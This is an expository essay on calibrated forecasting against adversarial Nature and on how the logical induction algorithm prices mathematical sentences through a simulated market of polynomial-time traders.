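Half the days were wet and the average forecast was 0.45, so the forecasts look close to calibrated when all the days are pooled. But the four days with a forecast of 0.5 were all dry and the other four were all wet, so the average gap is 0.55. Adjusting the rule doesn't help, because Nature responds to whatever number the new rule produces.

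### A Nature too slow to compute the forecast

The argument works only if Nature knows the forecast before it chooses the weather. In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) call forecasts *leaky* if Nature learns them in advance. They point out that even secret forecasts are leaky if they are deterministic and Nature has the computing power to run Forecaster's program on the past record.

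Suppose instead that Nature is too slow to work out the secret forecasts. For example, Nature might be one of a million known programs that each choose the day's weather within a second, while Forecaster has time to run them all. Forecaster can then discard every program that has ever been wrong and set the probability of rain to the share of remaining programs that choose rain. The correct program is never discarded, so the probabilities Forecaster gives to the actual weather multiply to at least one in a million. The differences between forecast and outcome therefore add up to at most ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, however long the game lasts. After 10,000 days, the calibration error is below 0.0014.

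This is Bayesian updating again, and it works because Forecaster is fast enough for realizability to hold. Dawid's Nature for this Forecaster isn't one of the million programs, because it would have to run all of them, which takes about twelve days of computing for each day's weather. A Nature with that much time would beat Forecaster. To withstand a Nature with unlimited time, Forecaster needs either randomness that Nature can't predict or a more forgiving test.

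### Forecasts drawn at random

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes forecasts can be calibrated against every Nature. Nature may know Forecaster's program and all the earlier forecasts, but it must choose today's weather before it sees today's random draw. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the paper, saying the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

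In 1995 Hart found a short proof that uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games in which both players may randomise. By the theorem, if Forecaster has a reply to each strategy of Nature that keeps the expected error below a certain level, then a single random strategy keeps it below that level whatever Nature does. In the game of matching pennies, a player who knows the opponent's odds of showing heads can win at least half the time. There must therefore be one strategy that wins at least half the time against every opponent, and tossing a fair coin is such a strategy.

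For calibration, the proof goes as follows:

1. Allow only *N* evenly spaced forecasts, so that every probability is within 1/(2*N*) of one of them, and play for *T* days. This makes the game finite.
2. Suppose Forecaster knew Nature's strategy. It would then know the chance of rain each day and could announce the nearest allowed forecast. Rounding adds at most 1/(2*N*) to the average error.
3. Chance adds some more. On *n* days with the same forecast, the number of wet days typically differs from its expected value by at most ½√*n*. Over all *N* forecasts, these differences add up to at most ½√(*NT*), or ½√(*N*/*T*) per day.
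4. If *T* = *N*³, this is also 1/(2*N*), so the expected error is at most 1/*N*.
5. By the minimax theorem, some random strategy does equally well without knowing Nature's strategy.

A thousand days are therefore enough for an expected error of 0.1, and a million for 0.01. The proof doesn't construct the strategy, and searching for it directly is infeasible. With ten allowed forecasts and only ten days, Forecaster has 10¹⁰²³ deterministic strategies to mix, because it must choose a forecast for each of 1,023 possible records of past weather.

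Foster published an explicit method in 1999 that needs almost no computing. Forecaster divides the probabilities into ten equal ranges and uses only their midpoints as forecasts. If Forecaster has never used one of these forecasts, or the frequency of rain after it lies within its range, Forecaster announces it. Otherwise, it must have rained too often after the lowest forecast and too rarely after the highest. There must then be two neighboring forecasts where it rained too often after the lower and too rarely after the higher, and Forecaster chooses between those two at random.

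Suppose these are the ranges around 0.25 and 0.35, which meet at 0.3. So far, days with a forecast of 0.25 have included 6 more wet days than a frequency of 0.3 would give, and days with a forecast of 0.35 have included 4 fewer. The forecaster now says 0.25 with probability 0.4 and 0.35 with probability 0.6. If it rains, either the excess of 6 grows by 0.7, with probability 0.4, or the shortfall of 4 shrinks by 0.7, with probability 0.6. Since 0.4 × 6 = 0.6 × 4, these effects cancel on average, and the sum of the squared imbalances grows by at most 1. The same holds if it stays dry. After *T* days, the expected sum of squares is therefore at most *T*, and the sizes of the imbalances add up to at most √(10*T*) on average. After 1,000 days, that is 0.1 per day. The distance from a midpoint to the edge of its range adds 0.05, so the expected error is at most 0.15.

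Nature can know that the next forecast will be 0.25 or 0.35, and the probability of each, without gaining anything. With finer ranges the two candidates could be 0.2999 and 0.3001, so Forecaster needs very little randomness. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, proves that the candidates can be arbitrarily close together and that Forecaster needs no more of them than there are possible outcomes. He also adds bets against the random number generator. Forecaster can ensure that whenever a bettor grows rich from the forecasts, the bets against the generator do almost as well, so the fault lies in the generator. If Forecaster's "random" numbers come from a program that Nature can predict, Dawid's argument applies again.

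Randomness also helps with tests that look for patterns, such as the rule "be calibrated on even days". *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2011) uses a minimax argument to show that for any finite list of such rules, some random strategy satisfies them all, even if the rules depend on the past and on the current forecast. By the paper's bound, about 680,000 days are enough to keep the error within 0.1 with 99% probability for one rule, and about 2.1 million days are enough for a million rules. The errors are averaged over all days, so a rule that rarely applies barely constrains the forecasts. The proof gives no efficient way to find the forecasts.

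### Choosing the forecast where the bettor stakes nothing

In defensive forecasting, Forecaster doesn't randomise and Nature may see each forecast before choosing the weather. Vovk and colleagues restrict the bettor instead. Before each forecast, the bettor must state how many tickets *S*(*p*) they would buy at every possible price *p*, with a negative number meaning a sale. *S* must be continuous, so a small enough change in the forecast changes the stake only slightly. Forecaster then chooses as follows:

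- If *S*(*p*) = 0 for some *p*, announce that *p*.
- If *S*(*p*) is positive for every *p*, announce 1.
- If *S*(*p*) is negative for every *p*, announce 0.

One of these cases always applies, because a continuous function that is positive somewhere and negative somewhere else must be zero in between. The bettor's capital changes by *S*(*p*)(*y* − *p*), where *y* is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. In the first case the change is zero. In the second, the bettor buys tickets at a price of 1, and no ticket pays more than that. In the third, the bettor sells tickets at a price of 0, so he can't gain from the sale. So the capital never grows, whatever Nature does. Vovk credits essentially the same result, from 1976, to Leonid Levin.

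A bettor can profit from Dawid's Nature by buying a ticket when the forecast is below 0.5 and selling one otherwise. This stake jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through zero, so the theorem doesn't cover it. If the stake instead falls steadily from 1 at a forecast of 0.499 to −1 at 0.501, Forecaster announces 0.5, where the stake is zero. Nature keeps the day dry, as it does whenever the forecast is at least 0.5, but the bettor gains nothing.

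*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the method as correcting past mistakes. Its guarantee covers only the bets that Forecaster has chosen to defend against, so bad forecasts can still score well. If the only test is whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain, the method forecasts 1 after a wet day and 0 after a dry one. The average forecast and the frequency then differ by at most 1/*T*, which is close to the best possible. But if wet and dry days alternate, these forecasts are certain and wrong every day after the first.

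For calibration, Vovk and colleagues combine many bettors, each of whom watches the forecasts near one value. In a simplified version, *S*(*p*) is the sum of all past errors *y* − *p*ᵢ, each weighted more heavily the closer its forecast *p*ᵢ was to *p*. Suppose there were two more wet days than forecasts of 0.3 implied, and one fewer than forecasts of 0.6 implied. With the weight exp(−(*p* − *p*ᵢ)²/0.04), *S* is positive at 0.3, negative at 0.6 and zero at about 0.496, which becomes the next forecast.

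In an experiment by Vovk and colleagues, this method and the (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) rule gave almost identical forecasts on 1,000 random bits. The next 1,000 bits were all zeros, and the 1,000 after that were all ones. The defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros, whereas the frequency rule's forecasts can only have fallen to about 0.25 by the end of them. During the ones, the defensive forecasts rose again after a pause around 0.5.

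Forecaster can find the zero by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten halvings locate it to within 0.001. Perdomo and Recht report that an approximate zero is good enough, and that for a fixed list of continuous tests the average error shrinks like 1/√*T*. Nature's computing power makes no difference here, but Forecaster needs several times the bettor's computing power, because it has to work out the bettor's stake at ten or more possible prices before every forecast.

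### Weak and smooth calibration

The continuous bettors correspond to a weaker definition of calibration, similar to the one Kusum's predictor meets. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster (2008) call a forecaster *weakly calibrated* if the average of *w*(*p*)(*y* − *p*) tends to zero for every weight *w*(*p*) that changes gradually with the forecast *p*. Their deterministic method is weakly calibrated on every sequence.

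Foster and Hart's *smooth calibration*, which they show to be essentially equivalent, pools days with similar forecasts before comparing forecasts with frequencies. In their example, it rains on 10 of 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Under ordinary calibration, which scores the two groups separately, the average gap between forecast and frequency is 0.33. But it rains on exactly 30% of the 300 days overall, so the forecaster is almost perfectly calibrated in the smooth sense.

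Against Dawid's Nature, a forecaster can give a 50.01% chance of rain on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The odd days are then dry and the even days wet, so half of all days are wet and every forecast is close to one half. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic forecaster can achieve smooth calibration against any Nature, including one that sees each forecast before choosing the weather. Their forecaster needs to remember only a fixed number of recent days.

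The loss from accepting this milder standard depends on how people use the forecasts. In this example, someone who bets a fixed sum on rain whenever the forecast is above 50%, and against it otherwise, loses every day. Someone whose stake grows gradually with the forecast's distance from 50% loses almost nothing, because the stakes are tiny.

People who need ordinary calibration can get it by randomly rounding weakly calibrated forecasts. In Kakade and Foster's example, the public forecast is 0.8606, and an observer rounds it to 0.87 with probability 0.06 and to 0.86 otherwise. The rounded forecasts have only a small calibration error in the long run. This holds even if the adversary knows the public forecast, as long as it doesn't know which way the observer will round.

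### How many rounds calibration takes

The minimax proof gives an average error of about *T*^(−1/3) after *T* rounds, or a total error of about *T*^(2/3). For more than two decades, nobody knew how to do better. Nature can force a total error of about √*T* by tossing a fair coin each day, because even if the forecaster always says 0.5, the number of wet days will differ from half the total by about that much.

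Qiao and Valiant's *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020) later raised the lower bound on calibration error to *T*^0.528. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues' *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) raised it to *T*^0.54389 and proved that some forecaster beats the upper bound of *T*^(2/3), by an unspecified amount. Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (October 2026) gave the first explicit improvement to the upper bound, lowering it to *T*^0.662942288.

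| Bound | Total error | Average error after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster can guarantee (Foster and Vohra) | *T*^0.6667 | 0.0100 |
| Forecaster can guarantee (Dai and Fishelson) | *T*^0.6629 | 0.0095 |
| Nature can force (Dagan and colleagues) | *T*^0.5439 | 0.0018 |
| Nature can force (Qiao and Valiant) | *T*^0.528 | 0.0015 |
| Nature can force (coin tosses) | *T*^0.5 | 0.0010 |

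The last column leaves out constant factors, so it shows only how the exponents compare. The improvement over *T*^(2/3) is tiny, but it rules out *T*^(2/3) as the true answer.

The newer results rely on Forecaster's ability to reduce old errors. Suppose it has rained too often after forecasts of 0.6, and Nature now sets the chance of rain at 0.5. If Forecaster says 0.6 again, the excess falls by 0.1 on average. More generally, Forecaster can reduce an excess of rain at a forecast by repeating that forecast when it is above the current chance, and can reduce a shortfall by repeating the forecast when it is below.

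Qiao and Valiant turned this into a game on a row of cells, where each cell stands for a forecast. The first player points to an empty cell. The second player may erase minus signs to its left and plus signs to its right, and then writes a plus or a minus in the cell. The signs left at the end stand for errors that Forecaster could not cancel. Dagan and colleagues let the first player reuse emptied cells. They found a strategy for the second player that makes the fraction of *n* cells filled after *n* moves shrink as *n* grows. If the first player could always keep some fixed fraction filled, a total error of about *T*^(2/3) would be unavoidable.

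These bounds count rounds and set no limit on Forecaster's computing time. The better forecasters of Dagan and colleagues and of Dai and Fishelson come from a minimax argument, which shows that they exist but doesn't give an efficient program. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, July 2026) gives a polynomial-time forecaster that also beats *T*^(2/3). It estimates the chance of rain each day, passes the estimate to the procedure of Dagan and colleagues, and corrects for the estimation errors. Its total running time grows like *T*^(7/2) log *T*, or more than 10²¹ steps for a million rounds. Foster's 1999 method needs only a few steps per range each day, so it remains the practical choice despite its slightly worse exponent.

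Limiting Nature's computing power would not bring the total error down to zero either. The coin-tossing Nature ignores the forecasts, and so does the one that Dagan and colleagues use to force a total error of order *T*^0.54389. The total error keeps growing against both, although the average error can still shrink to zero.

For smooth calibration, the number of rounds is now known up to a constant factor. The smooth total error is the largest sum of *f*(*p*)(*y* − *p*) over all weights *f* between −1 and 1 with slope at most 1. In the example with 300 days, it is about 0.02, compared with 100 for the ordinary total. Qiao and Zheng showed in 2024 that Forecaster can keep the smooth total to about √*T*, but could prove only that Nature can force *T*^(1/3). In November 2026, Ji and Gu proved in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that Nature can force at least 9√*T*/155.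 They developed some of the proof ideas with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Fair coin tosses don't prove this, because after too many wet days Forecaster can say slightly more than 0.5 until the excess disappears, and smooth calibration hardly penalises such small changes. Ji and Gu's Nature increases the penalty by setting the chance of rain to ½ + 3*S*/(4√*T*), where *S* is the excess of wet days over the sum of the forecasts. With 900 rounds and an excess of 5, the chance is 0.625. To reduce the excess by 0.01 a day on average, Forecaster must say 0.635. A test with weight ½ − *p* then gains 0.135 × 0.01 = 0.00135 a day, compared with 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 if Nature were tossing a fair coin and Forecaster said 0.51. If Forecaster lets the excess reach √*T*/3, here 10, Nature makes it rain every day from then on, and the excess can never shrink because no forecast is above 1.

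Ji and Gu's bound holds even if Nature must fix all the weather in advance. Nature then simulates the game using Forecaster's average forecast in place of the random one, so it needs enough computing power to work out that average.

The same order of growth applies to the *calibration distance*, the smallest total change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. A deterministic method that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues published in 2025 keeps this distance to at most 2√*T* + 1. After a million rounds, the distance that Nature can force is therefore between 29 and 2,001, or at most about 0.002 per forecast.

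### More than two outcomes

Calibration becomes much harder when there are many possible outcomes. With ten kinds of weather, a forecast is a list of ten probabilities that add up to 1. There are 92,378 such lists in steps of 0.1 and about four trillion in steps of 0.01. Foster and colleagues prove that with *k* outcomes, a forecaster can achieve an average error of about *T*^(−1/(*k*+1)) after *T* rounds. Leaving out constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 1,000 rounds with two outcomes and 10¹¹ with ten.

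Computing time can be a separate obstacle. With two outcomes, a deterministic forecaster can find the price at which the bettor stakes nothing by repeatedly halving an interval. With more outcomes, it has to search a higher-dimensional space, and Vovk's proof that a suitable forecast exists uses a theorem closely related to *fixed points*, which are inputs that a function leaves unchanged. Foster and Hart explain that ordinary calibration with random forecasts needs only fixed points of linear functions, which are easy to compute, while a method for smooth calibration can be used to find fixed points of any continuous function. Their *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) describes this as a contrast between a "minimax universe" and a "fixed point universe".

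Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, turned this into a hardness result about Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose a deterministic forecaster publicly predicts both players' moves, and each player responds as well as possible to the prediction about the other. In matching pennies, the first player wants the coins to match and the second wants them to differ. If the forecast gives each player a 0.7 chance of showing heads, the first shows heads and the second shows tails, so the forecast is wrong and a calibrated forecaster can't keep repeating it.

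Hazan and Kakade smooth the players' responses so that they change gradually with the forecast. Most forecasts from a calibrated forecaster must then be close to the responses they produce. In matching pennies, most forecasts must therefore be about 0.5 for each player, which is the equilibrium. A program can find an approximate equilibrium of any two-player game by running the forecaster, picking a round at random, and taking the players' responses to a forecast close to that round's forecast.

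If weak calibration were possible in a total time polynomial in the number of outcomes and in the inverse of the desired precision, this program would find approximate equilibria efficiently. Every problem in the class PPAD can be converted into the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, so all of them would then have efficient solutions. Most researchers think that is impossible, though nobody has proved it. The result concerns total computing time over all the rounds, so it does not show whether the forecaster would need too many rounds or too much time in each.

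*High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) shows that a forecaster who makes random forecasts over *d* outcomes can achieve ordinary calibration with average error ε in roughly *d*^(1/ε²) rounds, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Each round takes about *d* log(1/ε) computing time. Earlier methods needed a number of rounds exponential in *d*.

Each day, Peng's forecaster picks one of several simple forecasters at random. Each of these divides the whole period into equal stretches, with a different length for each forecaster, and forecasts the frequencies so far in the current stretch. These forecasts do badly if the outcomes change a lot within a stretch, but then the outcomes within shorter stretches must be less varied, as measured by their entropy. The entropy starts at no more than log *d* and can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of the simple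 forecasters can do badly.

Polynomial growth doesn't make the method practical. Taken literally, the parameters in Peng's outline require about 10⁹²¹ days to reach an error of 0.1 with ten outcomes, far more than the 10¹¹ above. The method does better when there are many outcomes and a large error is acceptable. For an error of 0.5 with a million outcomes, it takes fewer than 10⁶⁷ days, compared with about 10^300,000 for a method that needs 2^*d* days.

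Peng also proves that every forecaster needs at least about *d*^(log(1/ε)) rounds, again up to constants in the exponent. So if the error must shrink as the number of outcomes grows, for example as 1/*d*, no polynomial number of rounds is enough. Unlike Hazan and Kakade's result, this bound doesn't depend on an unproved assumption about computation, and it applies even to a forecaster with unlimited computing power. It also holds if Forecaster knows the true probabilities each morning, because Nature can keep changing them. A forecaster who reports them honestly then uses so many different forecasts that each has too few days for the frequencies to settle. Repeating old forecasts reduces the number of groups but makes the forecasts less accurate. A large gap remains between Peng's two bounds, since the exponent grows like 1/ε² in the upper bound and only like log(1/ε) in the lower bound.

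## How does logical induction work?

Defensive forecasting protects Forecaster against a listed set of bettors by choosing a price at which their combined stake is zero. Logical induction extends this to mathematics, where Forecaster has to price every sentence of a formal language at once and withstand every bettor whose program runs in polynomial time. A bet may take years to settle, and bets on undecidable sentences never settle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines what it means to withstand such bettors and gives an algorithm that does so.

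### Theorems, prices and traders

A *deductive process* is a program that publishes a finite list of proven sentences each day and never removes any. The standard example lists, on day *n*, every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. Every theorem appears eventually, but one whose shortest proof has a million characters doesn't appear until day one million. The sentences could also describe something outside mathematics, such as the pixels of a webcam image, in which case Forecaster would learn to predict the image.

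A *market* is a program that gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 each day. The price is Forecaster's probability for the sentence, and traders can buy or sell tickets at that price, each worth 1 if the sentence is true. Forecaster aims to set good prices long before the proofs appear. For example, Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers a program that must judge, before finding a proof either way, whether another program will cooperate with it.

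A *trader* is a program that writes a formula for its orders each day. The formula determines how many tickets to buy or sell on each of a finite list of sentences, given all prices up to and including that day's. It can use prices and fractions, add and multiply them, take the larger of two numbers, and divide by numbers that are at least 1. These operations are continuous, so the orders vary continuously with the prices, like the stakes in defensive forecasting. The program must write the formula for day *n* in time polynomial in *n* itself. A trader limited to *n*³ steps has a thousand steps on day 10 and a billion on day 1,000.

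A trader can be very simple. For example, it might compare the price of a sentence *S* with the price of "not not-*S*", then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, in amounts equal to the difference in price. If the prices are 0.5 and 0.7, it buys 0.2 tickets for 0.10 and sells 0.2 tickets for 0.14. Both tickets pay the same amount, so the trader gains 0.04 whatever *S* means. A trader can therefore improve the prices just by detecting that two of them are inconsistent. Garrabrant and colleagues see this as an important difference from Solomonoff's predictor, in which every hypothesis must itself predict the data.

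### What counts as exploitation

Defining exploitation requires a way to value tickets that haven't been settled yet. Garrabrant and colleagues use *worlds*, each of which marks every sentence as true or false. On day *n*, a world is still possible if it marks all the theorems listed so far as true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The algorithm treats a sentence that begins with "for all" or "there is" as a single unit, identified only by a number, so a theorem might amount to no more than "number 92,305 or number 19,666 is true".

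Many possible worlds are therefore mathematically absurd. For example, there is a world in which the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is both 3 and 7, until the listed theorems rule it out. Forecaster can't discard all such worlds, because it hasn't yet done the work needed to find out which ones are absurd. But it can always check, in finite time, whether given truth values for a finite list of sentences fit the theorems listed so far.

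In any possible world, a trader's net worth is the money it has received, minus the money it has paid, plus the value of its tickets in that world (tickets it has sold count as debts). The trader *exploits* the market if the set of its net worths, over every day and every world still possible on that day, is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. A forecaster whose prices satisfy the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

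Here are four traders, where *U* is a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

| Orders | Lowest possible net worth | Highest possible net worth | Exploits the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket a day on "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5, with the proof listed on day 10 | −4.50 | No limit | Yes |
| One ticket on *U* at 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| One ticket a day on *U* at 0.5 | No limit | No limit | No |
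| One ticket a day on *U* at ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on | Always above −1 | No limit | Yes |

By the end of day 9, the trader who bets on "1 + 1 = 2" has paid 4.50, which it would lose in any world where the sentence is false. On day 10 those worlds are ruled out, and its ten tickets are worth 5 more than they cost. It gains another 0.50 every day after that.

The trader in the last row never collects anything, because nobody will ever settle *U*. It still meets the definition of exploitation, because it spends less than 1 in total while accumulating tickets without limit, and worlds in which they all pay remain possible forever. Exploitation requires only a limited risk and an unlimited possible gain, whereas the bookie in a Dutch book has to win however things turn out.

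A trader's guaranteed profits also count, even if none of the sentences it bets on is ever proved. Suppose a trader buys ten tickets on *A* at 0.20 and ten on *B* at 0.30, for 5 in total. If the deductive process then lists "*A* or *B*", at least ten of the tickets pay in every remaining world, so the trader is at least 5 ahead. If the trader could keep buying at those prices, it would exploit the market.

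*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, presents the criterion as a weakening of the ban on Dutch books. The criterion ignores bookies who need more than polynomial time, and it allows an efficient trader to win any finite amount. Forecaster could lose a million to a Dutch book, correct its prices and still be a logical inductor. But the criterion also rules out some prices that don't allow a Dutch book, as the trader who bets on *U* shows.

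Demski's *Market Logic I* objects that logical induction gives no independent support to classical logic or to the ordinary laws of probability, because its definition already assumes classical rules when it values trades in each world. Eisenstat has worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every claim is either true or false. In that version, the prices of a claim and its negation need not add up to 1.

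### Prices at which the traders gain nothing

Garrabrant and colleagues build their forecaster from three smaller programs. One of them, the *market maker*, sets the prices. For example, in a market with one sentence and two traders, one trader might buy 2(0.8 − *p*) tickets at price *p* and the other 0.2 − *p*, where a negative number means a sale. Together they buy 1.8 − 3*p* tickets, which is zero at *p* = 0.6.

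At that price, the more optimistic trader buys 0.4 tickets and the other sells 0.4. If the sentence is true, the buyer gains 0.16 and the seller loses 0.16. If it is false, the buyer loses 0.24 and the seller gains 0.24. Either way, their combined gain from Forecaster is zero. The price is a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.2, with twice the weight on 0.8 because the buyer's orders respond twice as strongly to the price.

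With several sentences, the demand for one can depend on the price of another, and simple adjustment may never find the right prices. Suppose *A* costs *a* and *B* costs *b*, and the traders together want *b* − *a* tickets on *A* and 1 − *a* − *b* on *B*. A natural method is to raise each price by the demand for that sentence. Starting from *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.2, this gives:

| Step | *a* | *b* | Demand for *A* | Demand for *B* |
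|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

The prices go round in a circle, although both demands are zero when both prices are 0.5.

Suitable prices always exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous function from a cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves some point unchanged. Here, each point is a list of prices. The function adds the demand for each sentence to its price, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0. If this leaves a price unchanged, either the demand is zero, or the traders are buying at a price of 1 or selling at a price of 0. As in defensive forecasting, they can't gain in any of these cases, whichever sentences are true.

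Brouwer's theorem doesn't show how to find the fixed point, and some of its prices may be irrational, so the market maker searches for an approximation. It goes through all possible lists of rational prices and tests each list against every combination of true and false for the sentences traded that day. It stops when the traders' combined gain on day *n* is at most 1/2^*n* in every combination. The search always ends because the orders are continuous, so any prices close enough to the fixed point pass this test. These daily limits keep the traders' total gain below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

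The search is extremely slow. With 20 sentences and prices in steps of 0.1, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ lists of prices, and each may need checking against about a million combinations. Later days require finer steps and usually involve more sentences.

### Budgets and the trading firm

The market maker's guarantee covers only the traders' combined profit. If one trader gains 1 every day and another loses 1 every day, their combined profit stays at zero even though the first trader exploits the market. The other two programs, the budgeter and the trading firm, keep the losses of bad traders from hiding the gains of good ones.

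The *budgeter* limits how much a trader can lose. Suppose a trader has a budget of 3 and has already lost 2 in some possible world, and its next order could lose another 4 in that world. The budgeter reduces the order to a quarter of its size, so that the total loss can't exceed 3. From the next day on, the budgeter cancels all the trader's orders. Traders that never reach their limit trade as they would without a budget.

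Only the budgeter uses the theorems. The market maker tests its prices against every combination of true and false, including contradictory ones, but the budgeter ignores losses in worlds that the theorems have ruled out. For example, the trader who buys "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day has 3 at risk by the end of day 6. With a budget of 3, it has to stop there, four days before the proof appears. With a budget of 5, it never reaches its limit, because it has only 4.50 at risk when the proof appears.

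No single budget is large enough for every trader, so the *trading firm* runs each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. It also needs a list of all polynomial-time traders. No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the firm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, such as *n*² or 5*n*³ + 7. If a program hasn't produced a valid formula within its limit, it makes no trades that day. Every polynomial-time trader then appears somewhere on the list.

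The firm combines all these traders into one by giving trader *k* with budget *b* a weight of 1/2^(*k*+*b*). This version can lose at most *b*, so the firm loses at most *b*/2^(*k*+*b*) on it. Adding these limits over all budgets gives 2/2^*k* for trader *k*, and adding those totals over all traders gives 2. The firm therefore never loses more than 2, although it contains infinitely many traders.

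The firm also has to be able to calculate its orders, so trader *k* doesn't join until day *k*. On any given day, there is a limit to how much the traders who have joined could have lost by then. Budgets above that limit don't change a trader's orders, so the firm can add up their weights and treat them as a single budget.

On day *n*, the whole algorithm works as follows:

1. The trading firm runs the first *n* traders on its list to get their formulas for the day.
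2. The budgeter adjusts each formula for each budget, using the theorems listed so far.
3. The firm multiplies the adjusted formulas by their weights and adds them up to form a single formula.
4. The market maker searches for prices at which this formula gains at most 1/2^*n* in any world.
5. Forecaster announces these prices, and gives every sentence that the formula doesn't trade a price of 0.

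No real bettors take part, since Forecaster simulates the entire market.

### Why no trader can exploit the result

Suppose trader *k* exploits these prices. Its possible losses would then have a limit, so some budget *b* would be larger than all of them, and the budgeter would never change the orders of the version with that budget. Let *V* be this version's net worth in some possible world. The firm's net worth in the same world is at least *V*/2^(*k*+*b*) − 2, because all the other versions together can't lose more than 2. But the market maker keeps the firm's net worth below 1, so *V* is always less than 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*). The trader's possible gains therefore have a limit, which contradicts the assumption that it exploits the prices. The trades that the firm left out before day *k* don't affect this conclusion, since they can only change the trader's net worth by a finite amount.

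This limit can be very high. With a budget of 5, it is 98,304 for the tenth trader on the list and about 10³² for the hundredth. A trader's position depends on how the firm happens to number programs, so putting particular traders near the top of the list protects Forecaster better against them.

### Why Forecaster must out-compute the traders

Whether a sentence in this market is true can depend on its own price. For each day *n*, there is a sentence of arithmetic, *L*ₙ, that is true exactly when its price on day *n* is below 0.5. Its truth depends on the price just as the weather chosen by Dawid's Nature depends on the forecast. A trader whose orders could jump at a price of 0.5 would profit from this, so Garrabrant and colleagues require orders to vary continuously with prices.

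Continuity would be no protection against a trader who could calculate Forecaster's price in advance. Such a trader could do the following:

1. Calculate what the price of *L*ₙ will be on day *n*.
2. If it will be below 0.5, write the order "buy one ticket". Otherwise, write "sell one ticket".
3. Wait until the theorems settle *L*ₙ, and then do the same with a later sentence of this kind.

The order in step 2 is a fixed number that doesn't depend on prices, so it is continuous. Each bet gains at least 0.5, and the trader never has more than 1 at risk, so it exploits the market.

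If Forecaster is a program, a trader with enough time can always calculate its prices and exploit them. Some computable trader can therefore exploit any given computable market over Peano arithmetic, so the criterion has to limit the traders' computation. A logical inductor also can't calculate all its prices in polynomial time, because a polynomial-time trader could then calculate them too. The algorithm takes much longer than polynomial time because it runs more and more traders, with time limits that include every power of *n*, and then carries out the market maker's search.

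Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the construction also works if traders are limited to linear time instead of polynomial time, so their running time grows only in proportion to *n*. The resulting forecaster could be faster, but it would learn fewer patterns.

The requirement that trades vary continuously with price can also be replaced. In *Market Logic I*, a trader may buy below some price and sell above it, as long as it accepts any order between the two at exactly that price. This version uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem instead of Brouwer's. Kakutani's theorem covers functions that can have a range of values at a point.

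### Unexploitable prices as a market

The algorithm produces unexploitable prices by simulating a market of traders. John Wentworth proved a converse, that if no polynomial-time trader can exploit a set of prices, then those are also the prices of some market in which all polynomial-time traders take part.

In the one-sentence example, the market with two traders clears at 0.6. Suppose another forecaster gives the sentence a probability of 0.5. At that price, the two traders want to buy 0.3 tickets in total, so if a third trader sells 0.3 tickets, the market clears at 0.5. In general, the extra trader takes the opposite side of everyone else's combined orders every day.

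This would work with any prices, however foolish, if the extra trader could lose an unlimited amount. In Wentworth's market, it has a finite budget, like every other trader. It loses whatever the others gain, so it goes broke if they exploit the prices. If they can't, their possible gains are limited, and a large enough budget keeps the extra trader solvent forever. Infinitely many traders could have unlimited total gains even if each trader's gains are limited, but for any given prices, making the weights shrink fast enough prevents this.

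Conversely, in a market where every purchase matches a sale and the budgets add up to a finite amount, nobody can gain without limit, because the others would have to lose without limit. So logical inductors have exactly the prices that such markets can produce. A logical inductor doesn't have to simulate a market to find its prices, and the extra trader may need much more than polynomial time to work out its orders.

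*Market Logic I* describes a market of this balanced kind, in which the market maker takes no risk. In its example, Alice has 0.70 to spend on tickets and Bob has 0.30 to bet against her. The market maker sets the price at 0.70. Alice buys one ticket and Bob sells one. The 0.70 Bob receives and his own 0.30 are exactly enough to pay Alice 1 if she wins. When two traders stake everything on opposite sides, the price equals the buyer's share of the money.

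### Replacing the search with an oracle

The market maker has to search for prices because the prices depend on the traders' orders, which depend on the prices. A variant called *bounded oracle induction* uses a reflective oracle to resolve this circularity. This oracle resembles the one in Kusum's predictor but answers questions only about programs that finish within a set time.

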